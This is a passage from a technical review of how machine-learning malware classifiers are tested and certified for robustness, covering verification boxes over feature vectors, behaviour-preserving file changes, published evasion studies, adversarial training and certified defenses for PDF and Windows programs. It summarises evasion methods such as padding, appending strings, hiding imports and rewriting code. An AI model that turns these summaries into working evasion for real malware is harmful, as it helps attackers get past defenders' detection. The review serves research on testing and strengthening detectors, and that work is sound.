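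This is good evidence that the method withstands random noise like that used in its training, but much weaker evidence that it withstands an attacker who chooses each change. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the worst change can affect the classifier's output far more than a typical random change of the same size.

### Vectors that match no file

Even a valid certificate describes vectors, and most of the vectors in these boxes don't belong to any file. The value $a = 0.6$ in the toy detector was one example, and the byte histogram in the EMBER vector provides others. The feature extractor divides the count of each byte value by the total number of bytes, so the 256 results must add up to 1. A box that lets each result rise slightly includes vectors in which they all rise at once. Those results add up to more than 1, so no file can produce them.

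Counts cause a similar problem. If the feature that runs from 3 to 567 is a count, a limit of 0.56 doesn't reach the next whole number, so the box contains only one value that a file could have. With a limit of 0.1%, a count needs a range of at least 1,000 before the box contains a second possible value.

A "robust" answer holds even if the box contains impossible vectors, because a verdict that is the same everywhere in the box is the same for the real files in it. But impossible vectors make "violated" answers unreliable, because the counterexample may be an input the classifier will never receive. Some of the 81 files that the linear BODMAS model failed on may therefore have no real neighbour with the wrong verdict, so the 19% is best read as a minimum.

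A set of verification problems from the University of Lleida in Spain stays closer to changes an attacker could make. It accompanies Argelich's 2026 paper, *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification*. The classifier in these problems has 512 hidden units and 1,000 features, each recording whether a particular pair of neighbouring bytes occurs anywhere in the file. It misclassified 302 of 7,690 test files from BODMAS.

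The code in Argelich's *2026-IJCI first commit* turns a file into a query for a verifier. By default, it randomly selects a given number of the features that are 0 and lets only those change. Changing a feature from 0 to 1 means adding a byte pair that the file didn't have, which an attacker can do by appending bytes to the end. The query doesn't match real files perfectly, because appending several pairs in a row also creates new pairs where they meet.

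The code lets each free feature take any value between 0 and 1, including impossible values such as 0.6. Argelich has disabled a line that would force each one to be 0 or 1. Enabling it would exclude the impossible values but make the search harder, since 100 free features have $2^{100}$ combinations. The query also counts a change of verdict as a violation only if the other class's output is at least 0.55, so an input that scored 0.52 for the other class would change the verdict without being counted.

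### Programs that leave the box

The more serious gap for security is that a malicious file can leave the box without changing what it does. To evade the toy detector, the malware author can append a little over 200 ordinary text strings to the file. Windows ignores the strings, but they raise $b$ above 4, so the detector classifies the file as harmless. The certificate is still correct, but it covers only values of $b$ up to 4. The author could also have the program look up the memory-writing function by name at run time instead of listing it as an import. Then $a = 0$, and the detector misses the file whatever the value of $b$.

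A simple edit to a real file can also change its feature vector greatly. About 11% of the bytes in Anderson and Roth's example file are zeros, and appending a megabyte of zeros raises that share to 97%. This moves one feature across most of its possible range, while the limits in the BODMAS tests with all features were 0.1% or less.

In the test with the 96% result, adding a single byte of padding to a file puts it outside the box. Robinette and colleagues include file size in a group of 16 "memory related" features, which stay fixed when only the continuous and discrete features may move. The radius of 0.23 in Giri and colleagues' example has the same weakness, because an extra byte moves the raw EMBER vector by at least 1, and they do not mention rescaling the features.

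It is hard to choose the right features to vary. VeriVITAL's *Malware Detection*, a tutorial for NNV that uses the BODMAS classifiers, recommends changing only the features that an attacker could realistically modify, which is sensible advice. It then holds the hash features fixed, on the grounds that nobody can change a file's hash without changing the whole program. But the hash entries in an EMBER vector are the binned names described in the first section, not fingerprints of the file. An attacker can add an unused import and change one of those entries by a whole unit. (Even a true fingerprint changes if someone appends one byte.)

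Of the 2,381 features, 2,091 are in the two groups that Robinette and colleagues label as hashes. If these features are held fixed, the certificate excludes almost every file with an added import or a renamed section. If they can move by 0.1% of their range, most vectors in the box contain fractions of a name, and the box may still be too small to include one whole added import. A percentage large enough to include one would also allow thousands of other simultaneous changes, and the proof would probably fail.

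### The label at the centre

A certificate also depends on the label of the sample it starts from. It proves only that the verdict stays the same, so if the label is wrong, a correct verifier can certify the wrong verdict for every vector in the box. Robinette and colleagues compared the network's output with the label in the dataset and counted a mismatch as a failure. Argelich's code instead starts from the network's own prediction. If the network mistakes a malicious file for a harmless one, a "robust" answer means that it makes the same mistake for all nearby vectors.

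Even a carefully checked label may not be right for the whole box. The debugger in the first section had $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, which puts it on the edge of the box that the toy proof covered, where $a = 1$ and $b$ lies between 1 and 3. The detector is provably robust there, so it will always raise a false alarm on the debugger. Shrinking the box helps in this case, but not always. Feature hashing can give two different files the same vector, so even a box that contains only one vector could match both a malicious and a harmless file.

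*False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, measured how often this happens with image classifiers. It examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for networks that read handwritten digits. In one, a 0 had changed enough to look like a 6, and the network reasonably called it a 6. The researchers checked the 695 counterexamples for one network by hand, and their counts imply that 79 of these, about 11%, were not real mistakes.

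Afzal and colleagues propose a looser property. A group of other classifiers lists the plausible labels for the original picture, and the verifier searches only for changes that lead to a label outside that list. If a digit could be a 1 or a 7, the network may output either, but an 8 still counts as an error. The property does not suit a malware classifier, which has only two labels. If both are plausible for a file, the property allows either, so any classifier satisfies it.

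## How can changes that preserve a file's behaviour be used as tests, and what have they found?

An engineer can test a classifier by taking a file that analysts agree is malicious, changing it without altering its behavior, and checking whether the classifier still flags it. Such a test can cover files that a proof about a box of feature vectors does not, such as a padded file whose features fall outside the box but which still does the same damage.

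Software testers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. They use one when they don't know the right output for an input but do know how the outputs for two inputs should be related. Someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3, but the function should return the same value for $1.3$ and for $\pi - 1.3$, up to rounding. (The name has nothing to do with the self-rewriting viruses in Augusto's *Metamorphism*.) For a malware classifier $f$, a file $x$ and a change $T$, the relation is

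$$\mathrm{Mal}(x) \text{ and } T(x) \text{ behaves like } x \;\Rightarrow\; f(T(x)) = \text{malicious}.$$

To test this, an engineer needs a reliable label for $x$ and a $T$ that reliably preserves behaviour, but doesn't need a definition of malware. The only assumption is that two programs that do the same thing when used by the same people are either both malicious or both harmless. Most people would accept this, but it conflicts with defining malware by code patterns, since a rewritten program may no longer contain the pattern.

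The toy detector fails such a test. Appending 300 ordinary strings to its known malicious sample raises $b$ from 2 to 5, which lowers the score to $3 - 0.5 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the detector misses the file.

A classifier that flags every file never fails this test, so engineers need a second test for false alarms, which requires the classifier to call $T(x)$ harmless whenever $x$ is harmless. Zhu and colleagues' obfuscated copies of harmless programs amounted to such a test, and most antivirus engines failed it at least once.

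One version of this test needs no labels, so engineers can use files that nobody has analyzed. If a classifier gives $x$ and the changed file $T(x)$ different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong, whether or not $x$ is malicious. But the test doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and a classifier that misses both versions of a malicious file passes.

### Which changes make a fair test

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four constraints that anyone who changes real files should specify in advance:

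- **Available transformations:** which changes the tester may make, for example adding code but never removing any.
- **Preserved semantics:** which behavior must survive, and which tests check that it has.
- **Plausibility:** what the changed file must look like to pass as genuine when a person inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which cleaning steps the change must survive, such as a program that strips out unused code before the classifier sees the file.

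The 300 strings meet the constraints on available changes and preserved semantics, provided that the tester may append data and Windows ignores it. They meet the constraints on plausibility and preprocessing less well, because an analyst might find them odd, and a scanner that removed everything after the last section before counting strings would bring $b$ back to 2 and flag the file. The detector has still failed the test, but a product that combined it with such a scanner would pass. Plausibility and preprocessing therefore mostly affect how much a failure matters in practice, whereas if the change doesn't preserve semantics, there may be no failure at all.

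Most of the changes that researchers make to Windows programs affect one of four things. The first is content that Windows doesn't read, such as padding. The second is metadata that Windows doesn't need to run an ordinary program, such as section names or debugging information. The third is the layout. A tester can move code elsewhere in the file, and the program should still work if every reference to that code is updated. The fourth is the instructions, which a tester can replace with others that compute the same result.

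Each of these changes should preserve the file's behaviour, with some exceptions. A self-extracting installer keeps its contents at the end of its file and may fail to find them if padding is added after them. A program that checks its own fingerprint before it starts will detect any change.

### Why testers can't work backwards from a vector

A computer can search the feature space for failures quickly, trying thousands of vectors a second, but a failing vector can't reliably be turned into a program. Many files can share one vector, and many vectors match no file. The approach more or less works for images because a tester can set each pixel separately. Calculus also shows how a tiny change to each pixel would move an image classifier's score, but it can't do the same for changes to a program, because features such as the number of imported functions can't change by tiny amounts.

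The tester therefore has to change a file and see what vector comes out, and it is seldom exactly the intended one. Suppose the tester wants to switch on the feature that records a call to a certain function. The call needs valid arguments, and the code that supplies them brings its own strings, function names and dependencies. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. If $\delta$ is the intended change to the vector and $\eta$ the side effects, then

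$$\phi(T(x)) = \phi(x) + \delta + \eta.$$

The side effects of an addition can raise one program's score and lower another's. Suppose the added code comes from a debugger, contains 300 strings and imports the memory-writing function. The toy detector's known sample already imports that function, so adding the code changes only $b$ and lowers the score from 2 to 0.5. A malicious file with $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ starts at $-1$. Adding the same code to this file changes both features and raises the score to 0.5.

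Searching through vectors still has some use. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a permitted change to a file can fool the classifier only if some vector that meets the corresponding feature-space constraints also fools it. A proof that no such vector exists would therefore cover the files too, provided the set of vectors included everything that the permitted changes can produce. The boxes in the BODMAS tests did not meet this condition. Finding a vector that fools the classifier doesn't prove that a permitted change can fool it, because the vector may not correspond to any file.

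### Checking that the behavior survived

This method works only if $T$ preserves behavior. No program can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues call two files equivalent, relative to a chosen list of tests, if they give the same result on every test in the list.

One approach is to choose changes that preserve behavior by construction. In experiments on Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues added code to malicious apps and put each addition behind a condition meant to be always false, so that the added code would never run. That it never runs is partly an empirical claim, because they generated the conditions at random and one could in principle be true. They tried 100 million conditions and all were false. By the rule of three, the chance that a condition is true is below about 3 in 100 million, at 95% confidence. They also installed and started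 the changed apps on an emulated phone, which they describe as a smoke test, since it can't reach every part of an app.

The alternative is to run both files in a closed environment, record what they do and compare the records. This catches many broken programs, but it can't show whether the change preserved behavior that neither run triggered. Suppose ransomware waits for a command from its author's server before it encrypts anything. In a laboratory without a connection to that server, neither file encrypts anything, so the records match even if the change has broken the encryption routine. The records can also differ when the change has broken nothing. Two runs of the same file may differ because the program picks random file names, so it would be sensible to run the original twice first.

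Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, used recorded runs to check whether the changes in Gym-Malware, an earlier toolkit for testing Windows classifiers, preserve a program's behaviour. They picked 50 malicious programs at random, applied one change at a time, and compared each result with the original. They repeated the test with the changes in their own toolkit, MAB-Malware. The table shows how many files stopped running or behaved differently.

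| What the change touched | Gym-Malware | MAB-Malware |
|---|---|---|
| End of the file (padding) | 3 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Unused space in a section | 36 of 47 | 1 of 43 |
| Number of sections | 36 of 47 | 3 of 42 |
| Section names | 36 of 47 | 1 of 43 |
| Certificate | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Debugging information | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Checksum | 39 of 48 | 1 of 33 |
| All changes | 160 of 253 | 8 of 225 |

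Gym-Malware's changes broke 63.24% of the files, or 77% if padding is left out. Renaming a section and filling unused space are quite different changes, yet each broke 36 of 47 files, which suggests a common cause. Song and colleagues blame the software library that Gym-Malware uses to write the new file, because the library also makes unnecessary changes.

Padding altered the recorded behavior of two or three files out of 48 with either toolkit, even though it looks like the safest change. Some of those programs may read the end of their own file, or the runs may have differed by chance.

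These numbers cast doubt on earlier results, because "harmless" may well be the right verdict on a program that no longer runs. Suppose a study with Gym-Malware reported that a classifier missed 60 of 100 changed files, and that 63 of the 100 were broken. The classifier may have missed anywhere from 0 to 37 working malicious programs.

Song and colleagues list 19 studies of attacks on Windows classifiers from 2017 to 2019, and count only two that checked the changed files' behaviour. The other 17 studies' results may still hold, since at least one study only appended bytes, which seldom breaks a file. But a success rate alone doesn't show how many of the files that evaded the classifier still behaved as before.

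### Documents, apps and Windows programs

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested two classifiers of PDF documents. These documents can carry malware that exploits faults in the program that displays them. The researchers' software made random changes to a malicious document, got the classifier's score for each variant, and ran the variants in a closed environment to see which were still malicious. It then changed the most promising ones again and repeated the cycle. The search used the scores but needed no access to the classifier's internals.

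Xu and colleagues started from 500 malicious documents. For each document and each of the two classifiers, the search found a still-malicious variant that the classifier missed.

One of the two classifiers, Hidost, had already passed a test of this general kind. Its developers had designed it to resist evasion, and they reported that its misses rose only from 28 to 30 in 5,000 malicious files under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack". Xu and colleagues suggest that such tests were too easy because earlier researchers, including Hidost's developers, had assumed that an attacker could only insert content, since removing any would probably break the malware. Xu's search could also delete and replace parts of a document, and the closed environment filtered out the variants that no longer worked.

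The failures also showed that one influential feature the classifiers had learned to use was whether a document contained font objects, which has little to do with whether the document is malicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues' Android experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly 10% of them malicious. They tested DREBIN, a linear classifier that uses yes-or-no features, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the weight of any single feature so that an attacker has to change more features. Unlike Xu's team, they assumed the attacker knows everything about the classifier. Their software took working pieces of code from harmless apps and added them to malicious apps until the classifier classified those apps as harmless.

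Both classifiers missed every malicious app that the software managed to rewrite. Between 73.3% and 89.5% of the rewrites succeeded, depending on the classifier and on how far past the threshold the attack aimed. The rest failed because of bugs in a program-analysis tool, and Pierazzi and colleagues exclude them from the "100%" they report. They argue, reasonably, that a more careful programmer could fix the bugs, but the failed rewrites don't show whether the classifiers would have caught those apps. Most of the successful rewrites took under 100 seconds per app.

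Sec-SVM did force the attack to change more features, which is how its designers had measured its strength. But one piece of borrowed code can change many features at once, so the extra changes took the attacker little effort. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the defense's robustness. The hardening also made the classifier worse at detecting unmodified malware. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, ordinary DREBIN caught 5,330 and Sec-SVM caught 4,108.

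Song and colleagues chose 5,000 malicious Windows programs that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines flagged and that visibly misbehaved in a closed environment, which made the labels about as reliable as labels get. Their software received only the verdicts, not the scores. It learned which changes tended to work and tried those more often, removed the changes that had made no difference, and checked that the final file still behaved like the original.

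It found variants that evaded detection for 97.72% of the files that MalConv, the raw-byte network, had caught, and for 74.4% of those that the tree model on EMBER features had caught. A different toolkit succeeded for 63.6% and 50.0% of the same files, respectively, and Gym-Malware did worse than both. Testing with only the weaker tools would have made both classifiers look more robust.

Three commercial antivirus products did better. Song and colleagues tested the products' static scanners on 1,000 files and, for 32% to 48% of the files, found variants that the scanners missed. For a few files (33, 32 and 3 on the three products), changing a single byte was enough to avoid detection, which suggests that the scanner was matching an exact fingerprint.

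A miss by the static scanner doesn't always put the user at risk, because antivirus products also monitor what a program does when it runs. To see how much this helps, Song and colleagues ran 30 changed ransomware programs that the scanners had missed. Two of the products blocked them. The third product's behavior monitor missed all 30 and the files were encrypted, though the same product caught every one when it could query its maker's servers.

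By contrast, the tree-based classifier that Giri and colleagues tested on EMBER features still caught nearly all the malware that a tool had rewritten. Part of the difference may come from the classifiers and the files, but the choice of changes probably explains more of it. EMBER's features contain very little about individual instructions. Song and colleagues traced most of the misses by the two learned classifiers to changes in a file's overall mix of bytes, which rewriting some instructions may hardly affect. Giri's tool also rewrote each program without regard to the classifier's verdict, whereas Song's kept trying changes until the classifier missed the file.

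### Retraining on the failures

The obvious response to a failed test is to add the missed file to the training data with the right label, which is called adversarial training. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defenses, and found that most defenses borrowed from image classification didn't work well on malware, with the exception of adversarial training.

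In its general form, the method looks for parameters $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\lambda \max_{x' \in P(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) + (1-\lambda)\, L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of $x$, $L$ is a penalty that grows as the classifier's output gets further from $y$, and $P(x)$ is the set of changed versions of $x$ that behave the same. The inner maximum is the penalty on the version where the classifier does worst, and training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce it. The second term keeps the classifier accurate on unchanged files, and $\lambda$, often 0.5, balances the two terms.

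Nobody can compute that maximum over every working variant of a program, so in practice the training uses the worst variant that some attack finds. Li and colleagues therefore conclude in their survey that adversarial training is only as effective as the defender's ability to identify the most powerful attack. They add that no theory supports expecting a defense that works on the training variants to work on others.

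*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) applied the method to yes-or-no features, where making a variant only means changing some entries in a list. The method is much harder to apply to classifiers that read raw bytes, because every variant has to be a working program. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues worked with an attack that took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. They wrote faster code, trained on weaker versions of the attacks that needed less computation, and spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers. This cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days.

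The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after training on attacks of the same type, in the best cases that Lucas and colleagues report.

| What the attack changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the code | 90% | 5% |
| Instructions, replaced in place | 26% | 6% |
| Content outside the code | 84% | 30% |

These are large improvements, although an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time still has good reason to keep trying. Training on one type of attack also reduced the success of others by up to 65%, and a classifier trained on all three types resisted each one nearly as well as the best classifier trained on a single type. Training on random changes of the same kinds, made without searching for ones that fool the classifier, did not help against the attacks. The previous section described the same difference between random noise and worst-case changes.

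The attacks work only on unpacked 32-bit programs that a disassembler can process, and Lucas and colleagues kept only files that MalConv had classified correctly with high confidence. Of 13,906 malicious test files, 8,576 qualified. The success rates in the table therefore don't measure how well the retrained classifiers would handle variants of the other 38%, and packed programs are common among malware.

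They also tested an existing defense that hides a random quarter of a program's executable bytes from the classifier. The success rate of the attack that moves code fell from 86% to 65%, but the share of ordinary malware that the classifier caught, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, also fell, from 96% to 56%. The attack's success rate alone would have made the defense look like an improvement.

One way to retrain with less computation is to drop the requirement that the variants work. Lucas and colleagues' Greedy method overwrites the most influential bytes without regard to the file's structure, so the resulting files may not run. Retraining on them produced some robustness against all three attacks. The following year, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024), Lucas, Lin and colleagues described Greedy training as faster and promising but far less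 effective. They also pointed out that measuring robustness takes a lot of computation, because every evaluation needs its own working variants.

### What a passed test leaves open

A failed test is solid evidence of an error if the label was right and the changed file still works, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that the classifier makes no errors. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of the possible variants of a file. An engineer who tries 60 random variants has a 55% chance of finding no failure, since $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$. An attacker needs only one failure, and is almost certain to find one in 1,000 tries.

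Guided searches find failures faster, but they make a pass harder to interpret. The variants aren't independent random draws, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and a search may find nothing only because it got stuck. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could make changes that their search would never find, so they "cannot claim that a classifier that resists such an attack is necessarily robust".

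Time limits also affect the results. Song and colleagues tested the commercial products on 1,000 files instead of 5,000 because each scan took seconds or minutes. Their learned search beat random choice by 8 or 9 percentage points on two of those products. On the third, it found failures sooner, but random choice had caught up by the end, so stopping early would have exaggerated the difference between the two methods.

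A classifier can also pass because the tool used to modify the files breaks them. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier method of rewriting Android malware that broke most of the apps it changed. Apps began to fail after about ten modifications, but evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average. A tester who used that method and discarded the broken apps would probably have found no malware that evaded Sec-SVM, and so would have reported that it was robust.

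## Can a proof cover changes to the file itself?

A certificate can cover variants that no tester has tried, but in the BODMAS experiments a single byte of padding could take a program outside the box. Several research groups have instead defined the neighbourhood by edits to the file. One of their certificates covers every document an attacker can make by adding pages, another covers every way of overwriting one block of a program, and a third covers any 128 single-byte edits. The usefulness of each certificate depends on how the size of an edit is measured.

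### Counting the branches of a PDF

A PDF consists of objects that refer to one another, starting from a root object. The shortest chains of references from the root to each object form a tree, and the branches directly under the root have standard names. The /Pages branch leads to the pages, /Metadata to facts about the document, and /OpenAction to whatever runs when someone opens the file, which in a malicious document may be a script that exploits a flaw in the PDF reader.

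Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, measure a change by the number of these branches that it affects, which they call the subtree distance. If $B(x)$ is the set of branches under the root of document $x$, then

$$d(x, x') = \big|\,(B(x) \cup B(x')) \setminus (B(x) \cap B(x'))\,\big|.$$

Adding a thousand harmless pages is a change of distance 1, because all the pages are under /Pages. (Read literally, the formula counts an altered branch twice, once in its old form and once in its new form, but Chen and colleagues count it once.)

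"On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers" defines five properties, each requiring that a malicious document still be classified as malicious after a certain kind of change. One allows any insertion into a single branch, which covers adding a thousand pages. Two others allow insertions into 41 branches or into all 42 that the classifier recognizes. The remaining two allow deletions from one branch or from two, since Xu and colleagues' search had shown that deletions can help malware evade detection.

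The proof runs on feature vectors, so Chen and colleagues needed a box that contains the vector of every document the edits can produce. Whether such a box is small enough to be useful depends on the features. It would be too large for PDFrate, which counts things such as pages, because one insertion can raise the page count to the largest number the software can store. Hidost, the other classifier that Xu and colleagues evaded, records only whether each path on a fixed list exists in the tree, as a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues used 3,514 such features, of which 1,195 are under /Pages. Insertions there can change only those 1,195 features, and only from 0 to 1. The box therefore covers up to $2^{1195}$ combinations, including the vector of every document the attacker could make this way.

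### Training on an upper bound

An ordinary neural network with these features was 99.95% accurate, but the verifier could not prove the one-branch insertion property for any of the 3,416 malicious test documents. Chen and colleagues therefore trained networks to have the property. For a document $x$ with label $y$, the training penalty was

$$L\big(y, f_\theta(x)\big) + \max_{x' \in D(x)} L\big(y, f_\theta(x')\big),$$

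where $D(x)$ is the set of vectors that the property allows. Adversarial training, described in the previous section, estimates a similar maximum by running an attack. Chen and colleagues' software instead passes the whole box through the network and calculates a value that the penalty cannot exceed. Lowering that value during training limits the damage from every edit in the set, including edits that no known attack would find.

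The table compares four of their networks. The last four columns give the share of malicious test documents for which the verifier proved the property.

| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Insert, 1 branch | Insert, all 42 | Delete, 1 branch | Delete, 2 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.95% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.25% | 49.82% |
| Adversarial | 99.92% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% | 98.51% | 87.47% |
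| Upper bound, one-branch edits | 99.74% | 0.56% | 91.86% | 0% | 99.68% | 85.28% |
| Upper bound, one-branch edits and all insertions | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.00% | 88.99% | 99.03% | 58.58% |

The third and fourth networks raised more false alarms than the ordinary one, though the difference looks negligible in the accuracy column. Of the 2,698 harmless test documents, the ordinary network flagged about 2, the third about 15 and the fourth about 51. The last two networks also took 84 minutes each to train, against less than a minute for the ordinary one.

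An attack can fail even when the verified share is 0%. When Chen and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network with insertions into one branch, the attack failed on 84.6% of the documents. The true share of robust documents is therefore between 0% and 84.6%. For the third network, the same two methods give a much narrower range, from 91.86% to 99.97%.

The verifier's figures can be too low even where the network is robust. Another network, trained only to withstand insertions into all 42 branches, had a verified share of 99.21% for that property but only 91.86% for insertions into one branch. The 42-branch property also covers insertions into only one branch, so the true figure for one branch must be at least 99.21%.

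### Documents outside the properties

The third network's certificates don't cover an attacker who inserts material into two branches. Chen and colleagues strengthened Xu's search, allowed it to make any edits, and ran it on about 500 malicious documents. For every document, it eventually found a working variant that evaded this network. The proofs did make the search harder, as evasion took up to 475 changed features per document, compared with at most 133 for the ordinary network. The fourth network required a specially adapted attack, which after three weeks had still failed on 44% of the documents.

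They also tried the reverse, inserting malicious content into a harmless document. The ordinary network and the third network both missed all 250 resulting files, while the fourth caught 50.8%. None of the five properties covers these files because each starts from a malicious document.

The problem with the deletion properties is that they cover too much. Deleting the /OpenAction branch may delete the exploit and leave a harmless document, which the property still requires the classifier to call malicious. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as false alarms on ordinary documents don't rise. That seems sensible, but if a mail filter cleans a document by removing a script that was all in one branch, the classifier will provably flag the cleaned document too.

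Giri and colleagues describe a later PDF classifier, CertRob, which Gao and Yan presented in 2024. It uses randomized smoothing, the majority vote over randomly altered copies described earlier, but constrains how the features can be altered. It also sets priorities using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a verdict among the features. Gao and Yan intended it to withstand changes to documents as well as to vectors. Certificates from randomized smoothing normally hold only with a stated probability, because the software estimates the vote from a sample. Chen and colleagues' proofs are deterministic, so they don't depend on chance.

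### Letting parts of a program vote

Classifiers that read raw bytes have no list of named branches. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) limits the effect of an edit by cutting the input, up to 2 megabytes, into equal windows. MalConv classifies each window separately, and the majority decides, with a tie counting as malicious.

Suppose 20 windows vote 15 to 5 for "malicious". If an attacker's change touches 4 windows, the worst outcome is that all 4 had voted "malicious" and now switch, which leaves 11 to 9. A change that touches 5 can force a tie, which DRSM still calls malicious. With 6, the vote can become 9 to 11 and the classifier misses the file. Each switched vote narrows the gap by two, so if $n_m$ windows vote "malicious" and $n_h$ "harmless", the verdict is safe against any change that touches at most $\Delta$ windows when

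$$n_m \ge n_h + 2\Delta.$$

A block of $p$ consecutive bytes touches at most $\lceil p/w \rceil + 1$ windows of $w$ bytes, where the extra 1 allows for a block that starts in the middle of a window. With 20 windows of about 105,000 bytes each, a vote of 15 to 5 therefore survives if an attacker overwrites any single block of up to about 419,000 bytes. This certificate is deterministic because DRSM can run MalConv on all 20 windows and count the votes exactly.

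The table shows results on test files for different numbers of windows. A file counts as certified if its verdict is correct and cannot change when an attacker controls any two windows. The second column gives the calculated size of the largest block that can never touch more than two windows.

| Windows | Largest block covered | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary MalConv) | none | 98.61% | none |
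| 4 | 524,000 bytes | 98.18% | 12.20% |
| 8 | 262,000 bytes | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 16 | 131,000 bytes | 93.30% | 49.17% |
| 24 | 87,000 bytes | 90.24% | 53.97% |

Part of the apparent gain in robustness from using more windows comes from measuring it against smaller blocks. The 53.97% refers to blocks about a sixth as large as those for the 12.20%. The error rate also rises, from 1.4% for ordinary MalConv to 9.8% with 24 windows. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the smaller windows, which are less likely to contain enough evidence of malice for a stable verdict.

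The proof allows for a very large block of changed bytes, but it assumes the attacker changes only one block. Overwriting 419,000 bytes in a row could not reverse the vote of 15 to 5, but changing a single byte in each of six windows could in principle. An attacker who rewrites instructions throughout a program may change bytes in every window that contains code.

Inserting bytes also causes a problem. A byte added near the start of a file shifts everything after it by one place, which changes the contents of almost every window. Saha and colleagues allow their attacker to add bytes as well as overwrite them, but the count of affected windows is right only if the rest of the file stays in place, as it does when the new bytes go at the end.

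In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by extending a file's headers and each of its sections to a whole number of windows before classifying it. Injected content then occupies its own windows and leaves the contents of the others unchanged. The new windows add votes without changing existing ones, so a lead of $\Delta$ is enough instead of $2\Delta$. In the example of 15 to 5, an attacker who inserted ten windows that all voted "harmless" would only reach a tie.

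They also allow several changes at once, by adding up the windows that each could touch. By their formula, three separate two-byte changes could touch six windows, too many to guarantee the result of a 15 to 5 vote.

DRSM withstood published attacks better than its certificates guarantee. Saha and colleagues attacked each classifier with 200 malicious files that it had caught. An attack that moves pieces of code around the file succeeded 89.5% of the time against ordinary MalConv and 1% to 42% of the time against DRSM, depending on the number of windows. With 16 or more windows, no attack that used full knowledge of the classifier succeeded more than about 5% of the time. But a majority vote has no gradient for an attack to follow, so these attacks had to target the classifiers for individual windows. An attack designed for the whole vote might do better.

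### Deleting almost the whole file

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures changes anywhere in a file by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one file into another. A byte inserted at the start counts as one edit, even though it moves everything after it.

RS-Del makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability $q$, classifies the shortened copies, and takes a majority vote. The best results came with $q = 99.5\%$, which leaves about 1,250 bytes of a 250,000-byte file. Huang and colleagues suggest that this works because the evidence of malice is often repeated in a file, and because some of it, such as how often each byte value occurs, survives random deletion.

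The certificate is easiest to derive for substitutions. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes. With probability $q^r$, a random copy has lost all $r$ of them, and then it makes no difference whether the copy came from the original file or the altered one. Only the other copies, a share of $1 - q^r$, can vote differently. If a share $\mu$ of the copies of the original vote "malicious", the share for the altered file is at least

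$$\mu - (1 - q^r).$$

This stays at or above one half as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5 - \mu)}{\log q}.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. With $q = 99.5\%$, a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of 138 bytes, and a 90% vote gives 101.

Nobody can calculate $\mu$ exactly, because the number of ways to delete bytes doubles with every byte in the file. The software therefore uses 1,000 random copies to choose the verdict, then another 4,000 to estimate a lower limit for $\mu$. The limit is correct with 95% probability, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. That chance comes entirely from the sampling and doesn't depend on which edits the attacker chooses. Directly checking every file within 128 edits would take more than $10^{308}$ runs of the classifier.

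On the Sleipnir2 dataset, RS-Del was correct and certified at a radius of 128 bytes for 91% of the test files. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for plain MalConv. With false alarms held at 0.5%, RS-Del missed about 6.8% of the malware, while MalConv missed 1.8%. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised RS-Del's median certified radius from 137 to 688 bytes but lowered its accuracy to 83.7%.

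The method did worse on VTFeed, a collection of files submitted to VirusTotal. Deleting 97% of the bytes gave a median radius of 22 bytes and lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1%. Deleting 99% increased the median radius to 68 bytes but lowered accuracy to 86.9%. The harmless files in Sleipnir2 all came from a single Windows 7 installation with about 300 extra packages, so they were probably less varied than VTFeed's. The 91% may be optimistic for the files a security product has to classify.

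RS-Del can also be tuned to give malicious files a larger radius than harmless ones. Attackers seldom want a harmless program to look malicious, so Huang and colleagues tried flagging a file when as few as 5% of its copies were classified as malicious, and adjusted MalConv to keep false alarms at 0.5%. The median radius rose to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for harmless ones, while the miss rate hardly changed.

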